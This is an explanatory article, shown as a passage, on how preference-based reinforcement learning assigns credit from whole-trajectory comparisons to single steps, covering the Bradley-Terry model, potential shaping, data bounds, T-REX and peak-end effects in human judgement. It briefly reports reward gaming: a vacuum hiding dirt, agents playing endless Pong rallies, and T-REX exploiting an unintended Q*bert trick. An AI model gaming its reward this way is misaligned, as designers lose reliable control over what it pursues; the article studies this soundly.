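# How reward learning from comparisons of whole trajectories assigns credit to single moments

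## One judgement, many steps: the problem and the standard model

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a program to act well when nobody can write down a formula for doing so. A person watches two recordings of the program's behaviour and picks the better one, repeating this hundreds or thousands of times. One algorithm turns the choices into a scoring function, and a second algorithm trains the program to score highly. Researchers have used the method to train simulated robots to walk and do backflips. Developers of language models use a similar method, with pairs of written answers instead of recordings.

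The person's choice covers a whole recording, but the training algorithm usually needs a number for every moment in it, and the person never said which moments decided the choice. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, call the task of finding the states or actions responsible for a preference the temporal credit assignment problem. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the phrase to Marvin Minsky's 1961 question of how to divide the credit for a success among the many decisions behind it.

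### Steps, rewards and policies

A step is one state and one action. For a walking robot, the state might include the angles and speeds of its joints, and the action might be the forces its motors apply. A trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one behaviour. Raters, the people who compare behaviours, often see only a segment, which is a short stretch of a trajectory.

A reward is a number that scores a single step, and the return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory or segment. The program chooses its actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to maximize its expected return. Most algorithms also keep a value function, which estimates the future return from a given state if the program continues with its current policy. Reward and value can differ sharply. For example, a robot that has lost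 its balance but not yet hit the floor may still receive an ordinary reward, even though the value of its state is already very low.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function by hand, which is hard to get right. Wirth and colleagues give the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera no longer detects dirt, so it may cover the dirt instead of removing it. Learning from comparisons spares the designer this work, but a comparison provides much less information than a reward function.

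The experiments that brought the method to modern neural networks show how little information each judgement carries. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of clips of simulated robots. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and the contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. Suppose that one such clip has 60 steps. The robot turns too sharply at step 20, falls half a second later at step 40, and lies on the floor until the clip ends. In the other clip, also 60 steps long, a robot walks steadily throughout. The rater picks the steady walk, and the learning algorithm receives only that one label for the 120 steps in the two clips.

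(Many simulators would stop the recording when the robot falls. Christiano and colleagues removed that rule, because an early ending leaks information about the task that ought to come from the rater.)

### The summed-reward model

To learn from such labels, an algorithm needs an assumption about how rewards lead to choices. The usual one comes from a 1952 model by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, each item in a comparison has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is the exponential of a score, this chance depends only on the difference between the two scores. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings gives the odds of a game between them.

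Christiano and colleagues took the score of a clip to be its return. For clips A and B with returns R(A) and R(B), the summed-reward model is then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))),

where R(A) = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ), the sum of the step rewards in clip A. Put another way, the log-odds of preferring A equal R(A) − R(B).

Suppose the steady walk has a return of 3 and the clip with the fall has a return of 1. The exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7, so the probability that the rater picks the steady walk is 20.1 / 22.8, or about 0.88. Returns of 103 and 101 give the same probability, and equal returns give 0.5.

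The reward model is the function r, normally a neural network, and training fits it to the labels by lowering a cross-entropy loss. Write y = 1 if the rater chose A, y = 0 if the rater chose B, and y = 0.5 for a tie. The loss on one comparison is

−[ y log P(A preferred to B) + (1 − y) log P(B preferred to A) ].

When the rater picks the steady walk, the loss is −log 0.88, about 0.13. If the rater had picked the fall, the loss would have been about 2.13, and training would have moved the two returns closer together and eventually reversed their order. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which lowers the predicted probability from 0.88 to about 0.84.

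The formula is still in use. *PrefMoE* (2026), which learns rewards with a mixture of expert networks, starts from the same sum and loss, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses both in its account of the standard set-up.

The standard model makes some strong assumptions about people. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) singles out two: that the reward is Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, and that every step counts equally towards the rater's verdict. Christiano and colleagues noted in a footnote that the plain sum also treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within the clip. Their instructions to contractors sometimes pulled human judgement towards such a sum. For a robot arm reaching for a target, contractors were told to rate an arm that was near for a while and far for a while below one that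 kept an intermediate distance throughout. A sum of squared-distance penalties ranks two such clips the same way when their average distance is equal.

### What the label leaves open

The loss depends on the step rewards only through the two returns, so any set of step rewards with the right totals fits the label equally well. Suppose each step of the steady walk earns 0.05, for a total of 3 over 60 steps. The total for the clip with the fall must be 2 lower, but the comparison doesn't determine how that difference is divided among the steps.

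| Where the 2 points come off | Reward at step 20 (turn) | Reward at step 40 (fall) | Return | Probability of the rater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the fall | 0.05 | −1.95 | 1 | 0.88 |
| All at the turn | −1.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Evenly over 60 steps | 0.017 | 0.017 | 1 | 0.88 |

*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same ambiguity with pairs of five-step segments whose totals match but whose individual step scores differ widely.

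The arithmetic of training makes the point more concretely. The derivative of the loss is the same for every step reward within a clip: about −0.12 for each of the 60 steps in the steady walk, and +0.12 for each of the 60 in the clip with the fall. So this one comparison pushes down the perfectly good strides at steps 1 to 19 exactly as hard as it pushes down the fall. What separates them, if anything does, is other comparisons. Good strides also turn up in winning clips, which push their reward back up, whereas falls turn up mostly in losing ones. (How far this can go towards recovering the true step rewards is the crux of the case for the plain sum.)

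Some of the ambiguity is harmless. When two clips have equal length, adding the same constant to every step's reward changes both returns equally, so the labels cannot determine the overall level of the rewards. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a fixed spread.

With text, a step is a token (a word or piece of a word), but the standard reward model scores only the whole answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design, in which a small final layer reads the network's last internal state and outputs one number. The problem of getting from one judgement to many steps remains, but it arises after the reward model has scored the answer.

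### From step rewards to a policy

Fitting the reward model is the first of two stages. In the second, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the rewards that the model gives to single steps. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* describes a version for a fixed collection of recordings, in which the reward model labels every step and an off-the-shelf algorithm trains the policy on those labels. Christiano and colleagues instead ran the two stages side by side, sending new clips to raters as the policy changed. When they collected all the labels at the start, the results could be odd. In the video game Pong, for example, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies.

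Taranovic and colleagues object that training constrains the sum of rewards over a segment, while policy learning uses the same function's output at each step, which nothing has checked directly. This is correct as a description of the formulas, but early results suggest that it need not ruin the policy. With 700 human labels, Christiano and colleagues came close to matching training on the true reward across their simulated robot tasks. With 1,400 labels from a scripted teacher (a program that generates labels from the known reward), training on the learned reward did slightly better than training on the true one. They tentatively suggest that the reward model gave positive rewards to behaviour that is usually followed by good outcomes. If so, the model assigned some of the credit earlier than the true reward does, and this helped the policy.

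A policy can learn the right behaviour even when the reward model puts credit in the "wrong" place, because the value function carries that credit back to earlier steps. Suppose the reward model gives −2 to the fall and 0 to everything else. The value of a state is the expected reward for the current step plus the expected value of the next state multiplied by a discount slightly below 1 (Christiano and colleagues used 0.995 for their robots). The value is −2 just before the fall, −1.99 one step earlier, and about −1.81 20 steps before the fall for a turn that is certain to cause it. If a sharp turn leads to a fall nine times in ten and a gentle turn once in ten, their values at that step are about −1.63 and −0.18. The training algorithm therefore makes the gentle turn more likely, even though the reward model scored both turns 0.

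This works only if the program's experience contains both kinds of turn and the state holds enough information to tell them apart. The value function also carries the reward model's mistakes backwards just as efficiently. If the reward model has put the −2 on a patch of floor that the robot happened to be crossing, the policy learns to stay off the patch. A penalty on the turn itself is a subtler case, because it discourages every sharp turn, including those the robot could have made safely. A late penalty on the right event may well be better than an early one on an action that is only sometimes bad.

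### Three questions about one fall

"Which step deserves the blame?" can mean several things here, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

In one sense, assigning credit means finding which action caused the fall, given the robot and its surroundings. The natural test is to go back to step 20, make a gentler turn, and see whether the robot stays up. Pignatelli and colleagues describe credit as the influence of an action on an outcome, and illustrate it with a small decision problem in which the first action alone determines the result. Every later action is optimal, but only because none of them can affect the result. They also point out that commonly used action values measure a statistical association between actions and outcomes. A measure of causal influence would be more reliable when circumstances change, but it is much harder to learn from recordings.

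It is also unclear which moment made the rater reject the clip. The fall is the obvious guess, but an ugly lurch at step 20 might have decided it before the robot fell. The reason can also depend on the instructions. For one of the walking robots, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to look first at how far the robot moved to the right, and to use its height only to break ties. A rater who followed that rule might mark the clip down mainly because the robot made no progress while lying on the floor. The judgement may not be about the robot's behaviour at all. Wirth and colleagues warn that when two trajectories start in different states, a preference may reflect the starting situation, and clips cut from the middle of longer recordings generally do start differently. Christiano and colleagues tried to prevent this in their video game experiments by telling contractors to ignore how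 the program had got into its situation.

The remaining question is which steps the fitted reward model relies on. It might rely on the turn, the fall, or the motionless body at steps 41 to 60, which is easy to recognise and appears almost only in clips that raters reject. The test is to change a step and see how the model's output changes. The result holds only for that network, and another network with the same accuracy on the labels could rely on different steps.

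So it is quite possible that the turn caused the fall, the fall influenced the rater's choice, and the reward model's predictions depend on the body lying on the floor afterwards. A policy trained on that reward model might still learn to turn gently.

### Attention, and the views to come

Several of the methods that try to locate the important steps use a transformer, a type of neural network built around an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the standard form. For each position in a sequence (a word, or here a step in a clip), the network computes a query, a key and a value, which is a piece of content and is unrelated to the value function. To update one position, the network multiplies its query with the key of every position to get matching scores. It divides the scores by a constant that keeps them from growing too large, then applies a function called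 softmax to convert them into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 0 and 0 after the division, for example, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output is the average of the values under these weights. A weight of 0.79 on step 40 describes how one layer mixes its inputs, and showing that the final score depends on that step requires a separate test.

Researchers disagree about how to handle the missing information. Some keep the plain sum of step rewards and rely on many comparisons to work out what each step contributes. Others let the reward depend on history, learn attention weights over the steps, or use information beyond the label. Still others replace reward with regret (roughly, how far each decision fell short of the best one available) or update the policy on whole segments. For text, some methods split a trained reward model's single score across the tokens.

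## The view that a plain sum of step rewards is enough

The simplest way to handle the missing information is to keep the summed-reward model, with its equal weights and Markovian rewards, and not look for the moment that decided the rater's choice. This works better than one might expect, and a fair amount of theory now explains why.

### The case for leaving the sum alone

Short clips limit how far credit can be misplaced. If a robot falls somewhere in a clip of 1.5 seconds, a reward model that spreads the penalty over the whole clip misplaces it by 1.5 seconds at most. Policy training can often tolerate errors of that size, because the value function has to carry the penalty back to earlier decisions anyway. Christiano and colleagues also told raters to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, which suits a sum of step rewards. If a video game character was already dead when the clip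 began, raters were to treat its play as average, so the penalty stayed with the clips that showed it dying.

The steps in one clip also appear in others. The 700 human comparisons for a robot task covered between 21,000 and 84,000 steps, and a walking robot repeats much the same stride. Under the Markovian assumption, the reward model has to give the same stride the same reward in every clip, so the easiest way to fit all the labels is to put the penalty on the fall. If the reward could depend on everything that came before, the model could score the same stride differently in every clip, and it would learn little from one comparison that applied to the next.

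The early experiments partly support this view. Besides the robots, Christiano and colleagues trained programs on seven Atari video games, using clips of 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) and 5,500 human labels per game. With 3,300 labels from a scripted teacher, the learned reward matched or nearly matched training on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. It never did as well in Space Invaders and Breakout, although the programs still improved a lot. The same method taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Rewards for single steps were enough to teach this, even though a backflip takes many steps.

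### Learning from rankings of whole demonstrations

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) applied the same sum to much longer recordings. Its algorithm, T-REX, learns from mediocre demonstrations ranked from worst to best, and the learned reward is meant to produce better play than any of them. Most of the Atari experiments used 12 complete playthroughs of each game by partly trained programs. Ranking 12 playthroughs gives only 66 pairwise comparisons, each between two entire playthroughs.

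T-REX handles this by cutting the games up. It takes a piece of 50 to 100 observations from each of two games and labels the piece from the higher-ranked game as the better one. This produced 6,000 training pairs per title. Some of these labels must be wrong, since a good game can contain a bad stretch, and the method relies on the correct labels outweighing them. Brown and colleagues also never let the piece from the better game start earlier than the piece from the worse game. Otherwise the reward model might learn to assign a higher reward to the opening of a good game than to later progress in a poor one.

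The resulting programs beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout, T-REX averaged 221 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. Brown and colleagues then replaced the true rankings with judgements from paid online workers, who ordered 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game. T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

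A high score doesn't prove that the learned reward assigns credit well. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 points, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, even though its learned reward tracked the true score poorly. It had found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge, which none of the demonstrations showed. In Hero, T-REX scored 0, compared with 13,235 for the best demonstration.

The approach is still in use. *TROFI* (2025) trains its reward model with the same loss, again on pieces of ranked trajectories, and uses it to learn from a fixed set of recordings.

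### When totals determine the steps

A single comparison of segment totals does not reveal the value of each step. For example, suppose each segment has two steps, and b is a baseline step whose reward is set to 0. If many raters compare (x, y) with (b, b) and 88% prefer (x, y), the log-odds are about 2, so the rewards of x and y must add up to about 2. Rewards of (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit equally well.

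Suppose raters also compare (x, x) with (b, b), and 98% prefer (x, x), which is log-odds of about 4. The reward of x is then about 2, and only one of the three candidates fits this result.

| Reward of x | Reward of y | Predicted log-odds, (x, y) against (b, b) | Predicted log-odds, (x, x) against (b, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Observed** | | **2** | **4** |

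The second comparison helps because x appears in it without y. If every segment contained as many x's as y's, returns would depend only on their sum, and no number of labels could determine x and y separately. In general, each kind of comparison supplies one linear equation, whose coefficients are how many more times each step occurs in one segment than in the other. Asking more raters about the same pair makes that equation more precise but does not add a new one.

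This is a good reason to cut clips at random moments. If every clip with a fall also showed the robot lying on the floor for the same length of time, the model could not learn from the labels how much reward to assign to the fall and how much to the time on the floor. Random cuts make this possible because some clips end at the fall and others begin after it.

Comparisons of equally long segments also don't determine the overall level of the rewards, which is why the example had to assume a value for the reward of b. Adding a constant to every step's reward does no harm if every episode lasts equally long. If episodes can end early, a positive constant encourages the program to prolong them and a negative one encourages it to finish quickly. This may have contributed to an odd result of T-REX in Pong, where the program learned to play long games with no decisive winner. Brown and colleagues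 attribute the result to overfitting, but they also passed every learned reward through a function that made it positive, so longer games earned more.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined with unlimited labels, assuming that raters make errors exactly as the formula predicts. If raters compare segments of every length, down to single steps and even empty segments, the labels determine the reward of every step that can possibly occur. If they compare only complete trajectories from the start, an ambiguity called potential shaping remains. It allows any change of the form

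r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state, γ is the discount, and Φ is a function that attaches a number to each state and has the same value in all starting states.

Suppose Φ for the falling robot is −2 in states where it has lost its balance but not yet fallen, and 0 everywhere else, with γ equal to 1 for simplicity. The turn that unbalances the robot now carries a 2-point penalty. A gain of 2 points cancels the fall's original 2-point penalty. The penalty has moved from the fall to the turn, and the return of the whole trajectory is unchanged. A robot that regains its balance also gets its 2 points back, so safe sharp turns carry no net penalty.

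Comparisons of whole trajectories therefore cannot show whether the penalty belongs at the turn or at the fall. For many purposes the placement doesn't matter, because Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. This is perhaps the best argument for the plain sum. But training may stop short of the optimal policy, and the shape of the reward can affect how far it gets. A reward model may also have to score steps in a new environment that could not occur in the old one, and the labels don't constrain its rewards for those steps.

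The theory also depends heavily on how raters make mistakes. The percentages in the example revealed the size of the rewards. If every rater always chose the higher return, the same two comparisons would show only that x is worth more than 0 and that x and y together are too. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy comparisons of this particular kind are more informative than perfect ones. The scripted teacher in the 2017 experiments was a perfect rater, so the exact result from Skalse and colleagues does not explain its success. However, a wide variety of comparisons can make up for some of the lost information. For example, if one x beats three y's, the reward of y is less than a third of the reward of x.

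### How much data whole-trajectory labels need

Labels are limited, so it matters how many are enough. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare outcome supervision, where each trajectory has one score, with process supervision, where every step has one. They prove that, if the data cover the right states and actions, the extra data needed for outcome supervision grows only polynomially with the number of steps. The usual belief had been that a single score makes learning fundamentally harder.

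Their measure of coverage is called state-action concentrability, or C. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of the probability that the policy being evaluated reaches that state and action to the probability that the data-collecting policy does. A similar ratio for entire trajectories can be enormously larger. For example, consider a task with 20 steps and two possible actions at each, where actions don't affect the next state. If the data come from random choices and the policy being evaluated always takes the first action, each of its actions appears in half the recordings, so C is 2. Its exact sequence of 20 actions appears in about one in a million recordings, so the ratio for that trajectory is about a million.

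Jia and colleagues show that the small ratio is the one that counts. With n scored trajectories of H steps each, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most proportional to

H^(3/2) × √(C/n),

leaving out a factor for the number of candidate reward functions. The result assumes that the true reward is among the candidates, that the environment is Markovian, and that the trajectories are independent samples from one policy.

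A reward model might assign too much reward early in each trajectory and too little later, so that the errors cancel and every total is right. The proof addresses this by considering a state that many recordings pass through. What happens after that state doesn't depend on how the robot got there, so the recordings combine many different beginnings with many different endings. If the early error varied from one beginning to another, the endings could not cancel all of it. The early error must therefore be nearly the same for every route into the state. An error that depends only on the state is potential shaping again, and it does little harm to the policy. The guarantee covers returns, but single-step rewards may still be wrong.

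For comparisons, Jia and colleagues obtain a similar bound with an additional factor of V × exp(2V), where V is the largest possible return. The exponential part is about 55 when V is 2 and about 22,000 when V is 5. It grows this quickly because raters nearly always agree about segments whose returns are far apart, and distinguishing 99% agreement from 99.9% takes many labels.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives a more exact account of how much extra data a learner needs when it has one score per trajectory instead of one per step. To get within ε of the best policy on a task of H steps, the learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories in the hardest cases, and the paper's algorithm achieves this. With a score for every step, the known minimum is of order H³/ε², which is smaller by a factor of H, or 60 for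 a task of 60 steps. The paper's bound for comparisons grows with H in the same way as its bound for single scores, apart from constants that depend on the preference model.

Worst-case bounds like these are a rough guide to practice. Christiano and colleagues found that fitting the reward model to the true total reward of each robot clip worked much worse than fitting it to comparisons, even though a numerical score is in theory more informative than a comparison. They suspect that the totals were hard to predict because reward sizes varied widely.

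The guarantees also help less in some important cases. With text, the state is everything written so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that the small ratio then becomes essentially as large as the one for whole trajectories. The argument from recurring steps weakens for the same reason. Learning online, where the program has to gather its own data, can also be difficult. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example of a problem that existing algorithms solve efficiently with step rewards but that is hard with only the total.

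A plain sum of step rewards fails most seriously when the judgement is not a sum. Suppose a trajectory scores 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories a learner needs can then double with every extra step, even with good coverage. For 20 steps, by their bound, a learner needs more than 260,000 trajectories to bring the expected shortfall below one eighth. Nearly all the trajectories contain some failure and score 0, so they provide almost no information about which steps were good.

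### Why fitted rewards can come out nearly flat

Gao, Shi and colleagues argue in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the plain sum fails in practice. They trained a standard Markovian reward model on 100 or 200 comparisons from simulated robot-arm tasks and plotted its rewards along individual segments. The curves were almost flat, while the true reward rose and fell sharply. In a task where the arm has to pull out a peg, more than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the learned rewards clustered around 0.4 to 0.5.

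The loss keeps pushing the two segments apart after the preferred one has the higher return. The push on the difference between the returns is 0.5 when they are equal, 0.12 when the preferred return is higher by 2, and 0.02 when it is higher by 4. Just past equality it is almost as strong as at equality, and it never reaches zero. Their explanation, that most states settle at similar average values because the loss "stops pushing" once the preferred segment has the higher return, is therefore not right as it stands. A weak push would not explain the similar values either, because it would limit the gap between the two totals without determining how each total divides among its steps.

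A better explanation is that the labels contained too few contrasts. Each comparison pushes every step reward in a segment equally hard. In the example with x and y, if each step has its own number and training starts from (0, 0) with only the first comparison, it will end at (1, 1), the flat solution. Penalties on large network weights and similarity between neighbouring states can strengthen this tendency towards equal rewards. Only other comparisons, in which x and y appear separately, can move the rewards away from an even split, and 100 labels provide just 200 segments. Gao and colleagues' remedy supports this explanation, since it keeps the same loss, adds information from an expert demonstration, and produces sharply varying rewards.

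However, more labels of the same kind may not be enough. When Gao and colleagues doubled the number of labels from 100 to 200, the plain model's success rate fell in five of eight tasks, although results varied a lot between runs. This may be because randomly chosen segments add few new contrasts.

It is also unclear how much the flatness matters. With 100 labels, the plain model succeeded in 98% of attempts at pulling a lever and 92% at opening a drawer, but in under 2% at closing a box. Under potential shaping, a reward curve can differ from the true one and still lead to the same optimal policy. A curve that is flat within each segment can still be higher in good segments than in bad ones, which may be enough for an easy task.

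### Choosing the length of a segment

A segment of one step would remove the credit problem, since the label could refer to nothing else. Christiano and colleagues tried this on their robot tasks with 700 labels from a scripted teacher, and the results were much worse than with clips. Single steps would have needed significantly more comparisons to match the clips. A scripted teacher is never confused by a lack of context, so the single steps must have carried less information per label. This suggests that clips, at least short ones, are worth using despite the uncertainty about credit.

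Longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. Raters needed some time to understand what they were looking at, and after that, their viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to choose the shortest length at which viewing time had started to grow this way. Clips that are too short can also confuse raters, which may be why the program trained on human labels never got past the first level of Q\*bert.

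Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) compare complete trajectories of 100 to 5,760 steps in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. A single label comparing two of the longest trajectories covers 11,520 steps. They acknowledge that this makes credit assignment harder, and suspect that it caused some of the noise in their results.

They accept this drawback because their labels come from a scripted teacher that follows the summed-reward formula, which makes it more likely, but not certain, to pick the segment with the higher return. For short segments, such labels match human judgements poorly, since earlier research found that regret predicts people's choices better than summed reward does. When two complete trajectories start and end in the same state and the environment is deterministic, the competing models of human preference make the same prediction.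 Lengthening a segment can therefore make the label fit the formula better while making the reward for each step harder to recover.

T-REX trains the reward model on shorter pieces of play than the ones people judge, which makes some of the labels false. The right length still depends on the task. In the driving game Enduro, training on short pieces produced a program that scored no points, and Brown and colleagues had to go back to full games with some frames removed.

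## The view that the reward must remember what came before

A plain sum of step rewards gives a segment the same return whatever order its steps come in. This is a problem for a hospital robot that should stop at a disinfecting station before it touches a patient. If the state records only the robot's position, a segment with the right order and one with the wrong order can contain the same steps. The summed-reward model then predicts that raters will split evenly between the two, and more labels cannot change that prediction.

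Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on what the state includes. A designer who foresaw the problem could add "has disinfected" to the state, and a plain sum would work again. But designers don't foresee everything, and the relevant history may be in the rater's head rather than in the robot's surroundings.

### How people judge a sequence

Order matters a good deal when people judge their own experiences. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, describe four dental treatments in one week, with pain that either rises (2, 3, 4, 5) or falls (5, 4, 3, 2). Most people prefer the falling sequence, though the total is 14 either way. Researchers have found the same preference for improvement with payments, holidays and queues, and Ariely, Ziv Carmon and others have found it with physical pain.

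A better ending can even lead people to choose more pain. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for another 30 seconds while the temperature rose to about 15 °C, which was still unpleasant. When they had to pick one trial to repeat, 22 chose the longer one. Relief at the end seems to explain this, since 17 of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell in the last 30 seconds chose the longer trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly.

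According to Kahneman and colleagues, people make such choices because they judge an episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last one. Psychologists now call this the peak-end rule. The episode's length has little effect on the judgment, which is known as duration neglect.

An earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman is closer to reward learning, because participants judged a stranger's experience, much as a rater judges somebody else's behaviour. They read the stranger's discomfort ratings, one for every five minutes, and judged the episode as a whole. They considered the sequence 2, 5, 8 much worse than 2, 5, 8, 4, although the second only adds five minutes of discomfort. The worst and last ratings together accounted for 94% of the variation in the judgements, and duration for only another 3%. People judge whole lives in a similar way. In *End Effects of Rated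 Life Quality*, participants rated a wonderful life that ended suddenly above one with additional, mildly pleasant years.

These choices rule out the idea that people simply add up the pain, but they don't prove that people ignore duration. Ariely and Loewenstein imagine someone who adds up all the pain and adds the change over the last step. That person scores 2, 5, 8 at 15 + 3 = 18 and 2, 5, 8, 4 at 19 − 4 = 15, and so prefers the longer sequence while taking full account of its length.

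A better ending has a modest effect outside the laboratory. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the tip of the instrument rested in the rectum for up to three minutes before removal. The gentler ending lowered pain in the final minutes from 2.5 to 1.7 on a ten-point scale, and patients rated the discomfort of the whole procedure at 4.4 instead of 4.9. Their ratings correlated most strongly with average pain (0.56), then with peak pain (0.44) and final pain (0.33), and barely with the procedure's length (0.10).

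Later evidence mostly supports the peak-end rule. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between the peak-end measure and people's overall judgements. The average of the whole experience predicted those judgements about as well, and duration had essentially no effect. But the rule doesn't always hold. In three experiments reported in *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019), 988 people aged 2 to 97 were no less satisfied when a lesser gift followed a good one. When people judge an ordinary day, the average over the day predicts their judgement best and the ending hardly matters, according to research cited in *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care*.

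For reward learning, this evidence is less of a problem for the plain sum than it first appears. Raters usually compare clips of equal length, for which the average and the sum give the same ranking. Duration neglect therefore does no harm in these comparisons, and evidence that the average predicts people's judgments well also supports the sum. The sum can even reflect a heavy weight on the worst moment, if the penalty for intense moments is steep enough for them to dominate the total. Endings and trends are harder to accommodate because the same step has to count differently depending on where it comes.

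None of these experiments tested people who compare 1.5-second clips of a robot, and memory may matter much less there.

### Biases and preferences about order

The disinfecting rule and the cold-water choice both depend on order, but a learner should probably treat them differently. The rule is a legitimate preference, and a rater who watched both clips again with time to think would stand by it. The cold-water choice looks more like a bias. Kahneman and colleagues call it a mistake, because they doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would rather keep a hand in slowly warming water.

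The line between the two is not always clear. Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000), in *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"*, agree that describing the worst moment of a colonoscopy can be a proper answer to someone who asks how painful it was. Kahneman thinks people who later rely on such summaries will sometimes make choices they would not want. Ariely and Loewenstein think this rarely causes trouble. A better memory may also have value in itself. In the colonoscopy trial, 53% of the patients with the gentler ending returned for another examination, compared with 48% of the others, although the difference was significant only after adjustment for medical history and findings.

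Copying a rater's bias into the reward can be dangerous. Suppose a rater's verdict is minus the average of the pain at the worst moment and at the last. As the pain levels 2, 5, 8 and 4 unfold, the verdict falls from −2 to −5 to −8, then rises to −6, so the step rewards are −2, −3, −3 and +2. A policy trained on these rewards would gain 2 points by adding the last step, even though that step is painful.

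Leaving the bias out of the reward model can be worse. If a rater prefers the pain levels 2, 5, 8, 4 to 2, 5, 8, a plain sum can fit that choice only by giving a pain level of 4 a positive reward in every context. The policy would then seek out moderate pain from the start.

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, argue that the reward model should include the rater's biases, but they leave open whether the policy should pursue them. Their method cannot separate biases from preferences, because the equations are the same whether the relevant history is in the environment or in the rater's mind. Separating them requires other evidence, such as the rater's answer after a second look at both sequences.

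### A trajectory as a bag of steps

Early and colleagues treat reward learning as a case of multiple instance learning, in which labels belong to groups of items, called "bags", rather than to single items. The model has to infer what each item contributes to its bag's label. Here the bag is a trajectory, its label is the return, and the items are steps with unobserved rewards.

They add a hidden state, h, which is a short list of numbers that serves as a memory. It starts at a fixed value h₀, and a function δ updates it at every step:

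hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

The reward can depend on the updated memory as well as on the current state and action. The return, G, is still a sum:

G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁).

Training adjusts R, δ and h₀ together to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and labelled returns. If h never changes, the equation reduces to the plain sum. The memory can affect rewards but must not affect what happens next in the environment. A record of whether the robot has disinfected meets this condition, but a hidden switch that unlocks a door does not.

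The simplest illustration is a task called Key. A program moves around a square for 100 steps, and the state contains only its position. Each step in a treasure zone earns 1 point, but only if the program has already visited a key zone. The true memory is a single number that starts at 0, changes to 1 when the program enters the key zone, and stays at 1. The reward equals this number inside the treasure zone and 0 everywhere else.

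Suppose we have three recordings of an agent. In the first, it spends one step in the key zone and then ten in the treasure zone. In the second, it spends ten steps in the treasure zone without the key. In the third, it picks up the key but never reaches the treasure. A memoryless model must give one fixed reward to every step in the key zone and another to every step in the treasure zone. If all other steps get 0, the best fit is about 3.3 for the key zone and 0.33 for the treasure zone.

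| Recording | True return | Best memoryless prediction | Prediction with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, then ten treasure steps | 10 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Ten treasure steps, no key | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Key, no treasure | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |

The predictions are wrong for all three, and the policy would be worse. The agent would stay in the key zone for the whole episode, collecting 3.3 points a step, instead of going to the treasure.

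### Three ways to build the memory

Early and colleagues use a long short-term memory network (LSTM) to learn the memory from data. The network carries a list of numbers from step to step, and adjustable gates control how much of the old list to keep and how much new information to add. They compare three designs with a memoryless baseline that scores each step separately and adds up the scores.

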